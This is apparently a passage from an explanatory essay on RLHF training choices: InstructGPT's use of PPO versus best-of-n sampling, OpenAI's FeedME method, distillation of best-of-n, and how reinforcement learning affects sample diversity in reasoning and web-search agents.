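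Their methods were similar mostly because both teams took the three-step recipe from the summarization project. Both also kept fine-tuning after the loss on held-out demonstrations had stopped improving, and chose the final model by its reward-model score. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, although the held-out loss got worse after the first. They note that an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing books had found the same thing, so this unusual practice doesn't show that one project learned it from the other.

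### Why PPO suited InstructGPT

About 46% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data were requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions made up 12%, brainstorming 11% and chat 8%. The rest included rewriting, summarizing and classifying text. Writing a story about a bear at the beach requires no research, so each PPO episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score. This removed the difficulty of training on long browsing episodes, but also a likely advantage of best-of-n, the chance to try many searches and judge them afterwards.

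About 40 contractors supplied the human data. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine responses. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, which is far more efficient than spending ten minutes on a single comparison, as WebGPT's labelers did. OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO for 256,000 episodes.

PPO needs prompts but no example answers, so the policy could train on real customer requests that nobody had written a good response to. This is useful when customers ask for so many different things. Labelers had written 89% of the prompts in the supervised training set, whereas all of the roughly 31,000 PPO prompts came from customers.

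Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. WebGPT's PPO model was preferred to its supervised baseline only 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score differences of about 1.0 and 0.32.

Some of the difference probably comes from the baselines. InstructGPT's supervised model was trained mainly on labelers' prompts but tested on customers' prompts. WebGPT's behavior cloning model was trained and tested mostly on ELI5 questions, so it had less room to improve. Best-of-n might also have worked well for InstructGPT, since the reward model was trained on many customers' prompts. The 73% result shows that PPO worked well, but it doesn't show that PPO would have beaten best-of-n.

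InstructGPT provides some evidence against the suggestion that PPO did worse in WebGPT because the reward model had seen few PPO answers. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons also came from supervised models, and PPO still produced a large gain, although InstructGPT had more preference data and an easier task to optimize.

The InstructGPT team tested whether the model had learned only the preferences of the labelers who produced its training data. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of that data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. The team also divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. The drop is small, but all the labelers came from the same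 two hiring companies, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would suit the wider public.

PPO also suited the API because it improved responses without increasing the compute needed to generate them. Labelers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though the smaller model needs less than 1% of the compute per token. Some of that improvement came from the demonstrations, but PPO added to it. On a busy API, the compute saved on responses would soon have exceeded the compute used for training.

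### What PPO cost InstructGPT

PPO made the model worse at some tasks that GPT-3 could already do. With no examples in the prompt, the largest supervised model scored 57.7 out of 100 on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, and the PPO model scored 43.7. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax because the losses give developers a reason to prefer a more capable model that is less helpful or less safe.

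To reduce the losses, they mixed PPO's updates with ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}}\Big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(z)\big]$$

The first part is the same reward and KL penalty as before. The second, weighted by γ, raises the probability of text z from the original training data. With this addition, the SQuADv2 score rose to 59.9, slightly above the supervised model's but still below GPT-3's 64.3. The paper calls these models PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" usually refers to them. The extra data doubled the training time. Strengthening the KL penalty alone didn't remove the losses on SQuADv2, even with β at 100 times its usual value.

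PPO also needed tuning. In tests on the two smaller models, every run without the extra data diverged above a certain learning rate. The researchers could try only two learning rates at 175 billion parameters. Human ratings were poor both with no KL penalty and with a very strong one. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, which would fit this result if InstructGPT's runs without a penalty went past their best point.

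Best-of-n would have avoided most of these problems because it leaves the supervised model's weights unchanged. But it would not have fixed errors in the reward model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately, and only later mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges because they told labelers to reward responses that admit uncertainty, and the reward model learned this preference. Best-of-n would tend to select hedged responses for the same reason.

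### The reason the paper gives

Ouyang and colleagues don't mention best-of-n or rejection sampling in the paper, and they don't explain why they chose PPO over sampling. They say only that they followed the summarization project. It is plausible that they chose PPO because sampling takes more compute for each response, but that reason is inferred.

The discussion of alignment research in "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests another motive. The paper describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an important building block in several proposals for aligning AI systems more capable than people, and it presents InstructGPT as a way to find out how well RLHF works on a broad range of real requests. If the purpose was to study RLHF, there was no need to compare PPO with best-of-n first.

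The InstructGPT paper lists some alternative training methods for future work. One is expert iteration, which repeatedly searches for better outputs than the current policy usually produces and trains the policy to imitate them. Another is a simpler form of behavior cloning that uses part of the comparison data, which is close to what OpenAI did with the models it offered to customers.

### How OpenAI trained the models in its API

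OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers, which described how it had trained each one. The page is no longer online, but an archived copy survives. Together with the InstructGPT paper, it gives this sequence:

| Model in the API | Underlying model | Training for instructions |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated samples |
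| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated samples |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO with a reward model |

OpenAI called the method behind text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 "FeedME". It fine-tuned a model on human-written demonstrations and on responses from other models that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It did not use reinforcement learning.

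The ratings were a by-product of InstructGPT's comparisons. Labelers rated each response from 1 to 7 before ranking the responses to a prompt. With four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts, they rated roughly 130,000 to 300,000 responses. If one in 20 received a 7, OpenAI would have had about 6,600 to 15,000 extra training examples without any new labeling, similar to the number of demonstrations. The true share may have been quite different, but the calculation shows why the method was attractive.

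### Selecting by human rating

In both FeedME and best-of-n, a model generates many responses and a judge keeps the good ones. FeedME can also be about as selective as best-of-64. If one response in 20 earns a 7, keeping only those moves the output distribution by log 20, or 3.0 nats, compared with 3.17 for best-of-64. This assumes that all the samples come from one model and that the fine-tuned model reproduces the selected responses perfectly. Leike said that the samples actually came from a mix of previously trained models.

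Best-of-n and FeedME differ mainly in when the selection happens. Best-of-n selects for every request, whereas with FeedME, people select once, before training, and the finished model writes a single response. FeedME therefore costs as little per response as PPO. If OpenAI's main concern was the cost of serving customers, at least two methods, FeedME and PPO, could address it.

FeedME also judges responses against a fixed standard, whereas best-of-n compares them with each other. Suppose a request to define a word gets five responses rated 7, while a request for a difficult legal summary gets none. FeedME would add five definitions to the training data and no legal summaries. Best-of-n would return the best of the sampled legal summaries, even if it was mediocre. A team using FeedME might need to limit how many examples come from each kind of prompt, or lower the standard for difficult prompts.

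Finally, labelers choose FeedME's samples without a reward model, so a reward model's error can't cause a response to be selected. Labelers can still approve a bad response by mistake, but because they have to read every candidate, FeedME can't search through thousands of responses for the one that best exploits a mistake.

### Confusion over the name InstructGPT

In 2022, many people outside OpenAI believed, with good reason, that text-davinci-001 and 002 were trained with RLHF. The InstructGPT paper uses that name for models trained with PPO, and OpenAI used the same name for the models in its API. OpenAI's announcement mentioned in a side note that the API versions used a "similar but slightly different training method", but didn't explain the difference.

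The mistake led one investigation to blame RLHF after finding that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same response over and over to some prompts. The investigation was later corrected because OpenAI hadn't trained the model with RLHF. The index, published after the correction, showed what OpenAI had done instead.

The correction doesn't completely rule out reinforcement learning as a cause. If some of the top-rated samples came from models trained with PPO, text-davinci-002 could have learned to imitate them. To find the cause, researchers would need to fine-tune one model on samples from supervised models and another on samples from PPO models, then compare how varied their responses are. Outsiders couldn't run this test because OpenAI hadn't released the training data.

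The three models are also no longer available. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI told developers to replace them by January 4, 2024 with a model it described as "InstructGPT-style". By then, the name InstructGPT had covered models trained in three different ways, so an experiment on "InstructGPT" is hard to interpret without the exact model name.

This history also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI chose PPO because it was best for the product. The paper's main models used PPO, but the first two text-davinci models that OpenAI offered customers did not. OpenAI did use PPO for text-davinci-003, so it eventually thought the method worth using in a product. But that release doesn't show how much PPO improved on FeedME, since we can't tell from the index whether the two models had the same data and starting point.

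### What WebGPT influenced

The best-documented influence of WebGPT's result is on research into best-of-n itself. The WebGPT paper thanks Leo Gao for working on future directions. In April 2022, OpenAI's post "Measuring Goodhart's law" described best-of-n as competitive with reinforcement learning but requiring more compute at inference time, citing WebGPT as its example. Six months later, Gao published the study of overoptimization, which took up a question raised by WebGPT, with Schulman and Hilton, who had also worked on that project.

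There is much less evidence that WebGPT influenced how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The InstructGPT paper cites WebGPT once, in its discussion, as a method for improving truthfulness that could be combined with its own. People who worked on both papers may well have discussed the PPO result and drawn lessons from it, but the InstructGPT paper doesn't mention any. A team that had never seen WebGPT could have written the same method section by following the summarization paper.

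InstructGPT's use of PPO is consistent with accepting the WebGPT result. WebGPT's PPO model was still the better choice when a user got only one answer, so InstructGPT could reasonably have chosen PPO for an API.

### Anthropic and DeepMind

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained its own assistant at about the same time. The team used preference models, their name for reward models, followed by reinforcement learning. They also tried updating the preference models and the policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Labelers then keep judging the kinds of responses the latest policy writes, which directly addresses the problem that Nakano and colleagues suspected in WebGPT.

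Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so a policy has to diverge about four times as much from its starting point to double its gain in reward. Gao and colleagues later plotted gold scores against the same square root and found that the scores eventually fell. We therefore can't rely on the linear trend to continue, especially as a measure of quality rather than reward.

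Jared Kaplan, a co-author of the Anthropic paper, gave feedback on drafts of OpenAI's WebGPT and InstructGPT papers, and Amanda Askell co-wrote both the InstructGPT paper and the Anthropic one. So some of Anthropic's team probably knew about WebGPT's results before publication, but that doesn't show that they chose a method because of them. The conference version of the InstructGPT paper describes Anthropic's work as concurrent. Both companies were developing the same technique, and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the summarization paper at OpenAI, went on to lead Anthropic.

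DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow followed in September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how it retrieves information and was trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its closest documented predecessor is DeepMind's own GopherCite, although from the outside it looks like a conversational successor to WebGPT. Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues thank Jacob Menick and Vladimir Mikulik for their work on answering questions with evidence, and Maja Trebacz, who helped design Sparrow's retrieval, had also co-written the GopherCite paper. DeepMind didn't need WebGPT to learn that choosing among samples could help, because it already had GopherCite's results.

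Later summaries can make WebGPT's influence look clearer than it was. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists WebGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2 among the systems that used rejection sampling, which it defines as choosing the best samples with a reward model and then fine-tuning the original model on them. WebGPT chose answers with a reward model but returned them to the user and never trained on them. FeedME did train on selected samples, but people, not a reward model, selected them.

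## Using sampling and training together

The WebGPT team also applied best-of-64 sampling to the PPO model. Judges liked these answers about as much as best-of-64 answers from the BC model, so PPO lost the advantage it had on single answers. The team therefore left reinforcement learning out of the three models in its main evaluations.

WebGPT suggests two reasons why combining PPO with best-of-n may help little. Both methods optimize against the same reward model, so once PPO has exploited its errors, selection may mostly exploit them further. PPO also lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different outputs. Choosing the best of 64 answers helps little if they are nearly alike.

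### How a better policy can lose at n = 64

Suppose answer quality is normally distributed and the reward model measures it perfectly. The BC model's answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. PPO raises the average to 1 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.5. These numbers are invented, though the gain of 1 matches the earlier rough estimate for WebGPT. The table shows the average quality of the selected answer.

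| n | BC model | PPO model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.17 |

The PPO model leads until n is about 27. Its average answer is better than 84% of the BC model's answers, but it produces far fewer exceptional ones. The BC model writes an answer of quality 3 or higher about once in 740 attempts, and the PPO model about once in 32,000.

Errors in the reward model widen the gap, so the two explanations reinforce each other. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, then 80% of a BC answer's lead in score reflects real quality, as in the earlier example. The share is only 50% for the PPO model, because its answers differ less in quality while the errors are the same size. With these errors, the answers selected at n = 64 have an average quality of 2.09 for the BC model and 1.83 for the PPO model.

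### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

One way to combine sampling and training is to use best-of-n to produce the training data. A team samples n answers to each training prompt, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept. It can then repeat the cycle with the new model. This distills best-of-n into the model, so the finished model writes only one answer per request. OpenAI's fine-tuning on top-rated responses worked similarly, except that people chose the responses.

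Meta used best-of-n to produce training data for Llama 2 (2023), so users didn't have to wait for the extra samples.

If the imitation were perfect, each answer from the new model would be as good as the best of n from the old one. The best of m such answers would then be as good as the best of n × m from the old model. Three rounds with n = 16 would amount to best-of-4,096, and so would sampling 64 answers from a perfect imitation of best-of-64. By the formula for best-of-n, that is 7.3 nats from the starting model. Distillation makes a very large n practical, but it also brings the overoptimization that comes with a large n.

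By the same rule, PPO could have added only a little to WebGPT's best-of-64. PPO improved single answers about as much as choosing the best of four. If it had done so by imitating best-of-4, choosing among 64 PPO answers would have been equivalent to best-of-256. That is about half a standard deviation better than best-of-64, so its answers would be preferred about 54% of the time, a gain that would be easy to miss. Diminishing returns may therefore explain part of the negative result.

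The answers of a perfect imitation of best-of-64 would also vary less than the original model's. In the example above, their standard deviation would be below 0.5, but choosing the best of 64 of them with a perfect reward model would still give an average quality of about 3.6. Lower variety hurts best-of-n only when the policy loses some of its best answers along with the bad ones.

Researchers have also designed training objectives that aim for the best-of-n distribution directly. *BOND* (Sessa and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the Jeffreys divergence between the model and best-of-n, according to *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025). This divergence combines the KL divergences in both directions. One direction penalizes the model for missing answers that best-of-n would return, and minimizing it amounts to fine-tuning on selected samples. The other penalizes the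 model for writing answers that best-of-n would rarely return. Since best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the starting model's answers that score lower, this second part equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log u(y)] - \log n$$

Minimizing the KL divergence of the trained model from the best-of-n distribution is the same as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1 and a reward of (n − 1) log u, where u is the fraction of the original model's answers that the reward model scores lower. For n = 64, a median answer gets a reward of −43.7, an answer that scores higher than 99% of the others gets −0.63, and no answer can get more than 0. An answer that the reward model greatly overrates therefore gets hardly more than one that scores just above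 the rest. This removes some of the incentive to produce answers with extreme scores, but it can't help when the reward model ranks answers in the wrong order.

Distillation from a different, stronger model can extend the range of problems a model can solve, which distillation of best-of-n can't do because it trains the model only on answers it already writes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved many more mathematics problems than its base model, even when both had many attempts.

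### Training for the best of several answers

A team that plans to sample 64 answers needs only one excellent answer and a way to find it. Nakano and colleagues suggested that future research could adapt the reinforcement learning objective to improve the result of best-of-n instead of the average answer.

Bagirov and colleagues do this for programming problems, where the reward r is the share of tests that a program passes. They maximize

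$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k\sim\pi}\Big[\max\{r(x,y_1),\dots,r(x,y_k)\}\Big]$$

which is the average reward of the best of k samples. During training, the policy writes n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k. The method sorts them from the lowest reward to the highest and replaces each reward with

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\left[\binom{i-1}{k-1}\, r_i + \sum_{j>i,\; j\ge k}\binom{j-2}{k-2}\, r_j\right]$$

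The sum adds up the highest reward in every group of k answers that includes answer i. The first term counts the groups in which answer i has the highest reward, with the same weight as in WebGPT's estimator. The rest counts the groups in which another answer has a higher reward.

Take four programs that pass 20%, 50%, 60% and 90% of the tests, and let k = 2. The new rewards are 0.333, 0.333, 0.350 and 0.450. Reinforcement learning usually compares each reward with the average for the problem:

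| Tests passed | Ordinary reward minus average | New reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.35 | −0.03 |
| 50% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| 60% | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| 90% | +0.35 | +0.08 |

With the ordinary reward, training would encourage the program that passes 60% of the tests. The new reward slightly discourages it, because a pair containing it usually has a better result when the other program scores higher. The worst program is penalized no more than the second worst, since neither would be returned if a better one were available, so the policy can take risks.

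Bagirov and colleagues credit Walder and Karkhanis with an earlier derivation of this estimator, and add an approximation for updates that use samples from a slightly older version of the policy. PPO uses such samples when it updates several times on one batch.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter programming model on 2,490 competition problems from CodeContests and tested it on five benchmarks. When the trained model and the base model each wrote 128 programs per problem, the trained model's best program passed more tests on average on all five benchmarks. The average rose from 61.9% to 71.0% on MBPP, which has basic Python problems, and from 71.0% to 71.8% on the CodeContests test problems. Single programs also improved, from 31.7% to 37.0% on CodeContests. The training used only eight samples per problem, so a team doesn't have to train with as many samples as it will later draw.

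The new objective is less impressive when compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the best of 128 samples averaged 61.6% with the new objective and 60.8% with the ordinary one after one pass through the data. After four passes, the ordinary objective reached 62.7%, so longer ordinary training may help as much as the new objective on some tasks. On CodeContests, however, the ordinary objective stayed slightly below the base model even after four passes.

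Training WebGPT with an objective that depends on the highest score in a group of answers would be harder, because any answer that the reward model overrates would have more influence. The policy might learn to produce one greatly overrated answer in every group.

### Single-try accuracy and many tries

PPO's loss of entropy would also matter outside WebGPT if reinforcement learning generally makes models less useful to sample from. Researchers have studied this mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

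Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

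They also tested the entropy explanation by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but it still trailed the base model, so lost entropy seems to be only part of the cause. The test may understate the role of lost entropy, though, because a higher temperature makes every choice of token more random and doesn't necessarily bring back approaches that the model has stopped using.

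A change in which problems the model can solve may explain more. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the pattern to polarization, in which training makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 5%. After training, it solves them in 95% and 0.1%. Its average single-try accuracy rises from 27.5% to about 48%, but its average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and reranking help most on problems a model solves only occasionally, so losing those problems especially harms a system that relies on sampling.

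Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. In Liu's mathematical model, a policy chooses among a fixed set of strategies, and training changes only how often it chooses each. Using one strategy more often means using another less often, so if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, success on some problems must fall. If these include the hardest problems, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one as k grows. This need not happen if a strategy that training favors can also solve the hardest problems.

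The proof is less decisive than Liu suggests, because it assumes that each strategy's chance of solving a given problem never changes. The dispute is partly about whether reinforcement learning can make a model better at carrying out a strategy or teach it a new one, and the proof's assumptions rule out both.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the policy. In their experiment on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised single-try accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they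 trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

The best point to stop training depends on how many answers the system will sample, so a team that combines the two methods may train for too long if it chooses its checkpoint by single-answer quality. Nakano and colleagues chose when to stop PPO without accounting for selection among samples, and an earlier checkpoint might have combined better with best-of-64.

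### When the model can search

All of these studies concern models that answer without using tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, instead tested a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions required two searches in sequence, because the second depended on the first one's result. For example, to give the nationality of a film's director, the model first has to find out who directed the film.

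On these questions, reinforcement learning reversed the usual pattern. The trained model answered fewer questions correctly than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but more with 64 attempts (81% against 77%). Training also didn't reduce the variety of its searches. Over 64 attempts at a question, the trained model produced 45.5 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40.1 for the base model. Imitation did make the model repetitive in this experiment. A third version, fine-tuned on expert searches for the same training questions, produced only 14.7 different sequences and solved 73% of the questions.

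The trained model's lead over the base model at 64 attempts is small. Out of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model missed, and the base model solved one that the trained model missed. If the two were equally capable, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison with the imitation model is firmer, since the split was nine to one.

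*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader support. On four tasks, including programming and database queries, agents trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. But the lead shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when agents had only a few steps per attempt.

The trained agents needed those steps because their main advantage was in recovering from mistakes. On the programming task, the trained model chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time in ordinary situations, but 67.3% of the time just after an error. When both models continued from the same errors, the trained model succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the base model in 22.9%. Sampling again from the base model is a poor substitute for this skill on long tasks, because a single mistake that the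 agent can't recover from makes the whole attempt fail.

By this account, combining the methods should have been promising for WebGPT, because its policy could take up to 100 browsing actions. But its browser had no command to discard a bad quotation, which limited how much the policy could learn about recovering from mistakes through PPO. The reward was also different. Zhai and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues could check whether an attempt succeeded, while WebGPT used one reward model's predictions of human preferences for both training and selection.

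Using a selector that played no part in training would remove that overlap. In Bhatnagar's image experiment, such a selector improved the results of both the reinforcement-learning model and the base model. For text, a team could train with a reward model from the same family as the policy, as Malik and colleagues advise for PPO, and select outputs with an unrelated reward model.

### Web research agents in 2026

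OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) has become a standard test for systems that search the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as 1,266 hard questions with short, easily verified answers. WebGPT's task was quite different, because labelers had to compare two paragraphs. According to *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best scores on BrowseComp rose from 30% to over 90% in about ten months.

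Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to train such agents. *DAGent* (2026) describes a research agent built on the open model Qwen3. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's single-try accuracy from 40.0% to 49.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp, and from 46.6% to 53.4% on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

Sampling still helps current models a great deal on harder questions. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of 544 questions from links between Wikipedia pages, on which the best model they tested scored 34.7%. They drew 16 answers to each question from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A single answer was right 9.3% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right for 38.3% of the questions. Choosing the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence raised accuracy to 24.6%, which is about half of the possible gain and better than voting among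 the 16.

The model's stated confidence was far from its actual accuracy, with a calibration error of 48%. It could still work for selection, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and a model that is far too confident about everything can still be more confident when it is right. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it didn't include a version of the model trained without it.

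Some systems no longer select a single best sample. *Argus* (MiroMind AI, 2026) describes an agent made up of a Searcher, which looks for information, and a Navigator, which sends out Searchers, checks what they find and writes the answer. The developers trained the Navigator with reinforcement learning. The system gained an average of 5.5 points across eight benchmarks with one Searcher, and 12.7 with eight in parallel. With 64 Searchers, it scored 86.2% on BrowseComp.

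Best-of-64 discards everything that 63 of its attempts found. If one attempt identifies the right person and another finds the right date, neither may be enough to answer the question, but the Navigator in Argus can combine them. MiroMind AI also observes that parallel searches often turn up the same evidence, which is another form of the low-variety problem. Argus addresses this by using reinforcement learning to train the part that decides what to search for next, so training makes the extra samples more useful instead of competing with them.

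WebGPT's negative result therefore doesn't hold as a general rule for agents that search. With checkable answers and enough steps, reinforcement learning can add gains that are hard to get by repeatedly sampling the base model. But none of these studies repeats WebGPT's test, in which people judged long answers and a single reward model guided both training and selection. To repeat it with a current agent, researchers would compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, with one answer and with 64, and choose among the 64 once with the training reward model and once with an independent one. If PPO's advantage survived only with the independent selector, errors shared by training and selection would be the main cause. If it disappeared with both, the loss of variety would be the more likely cause.
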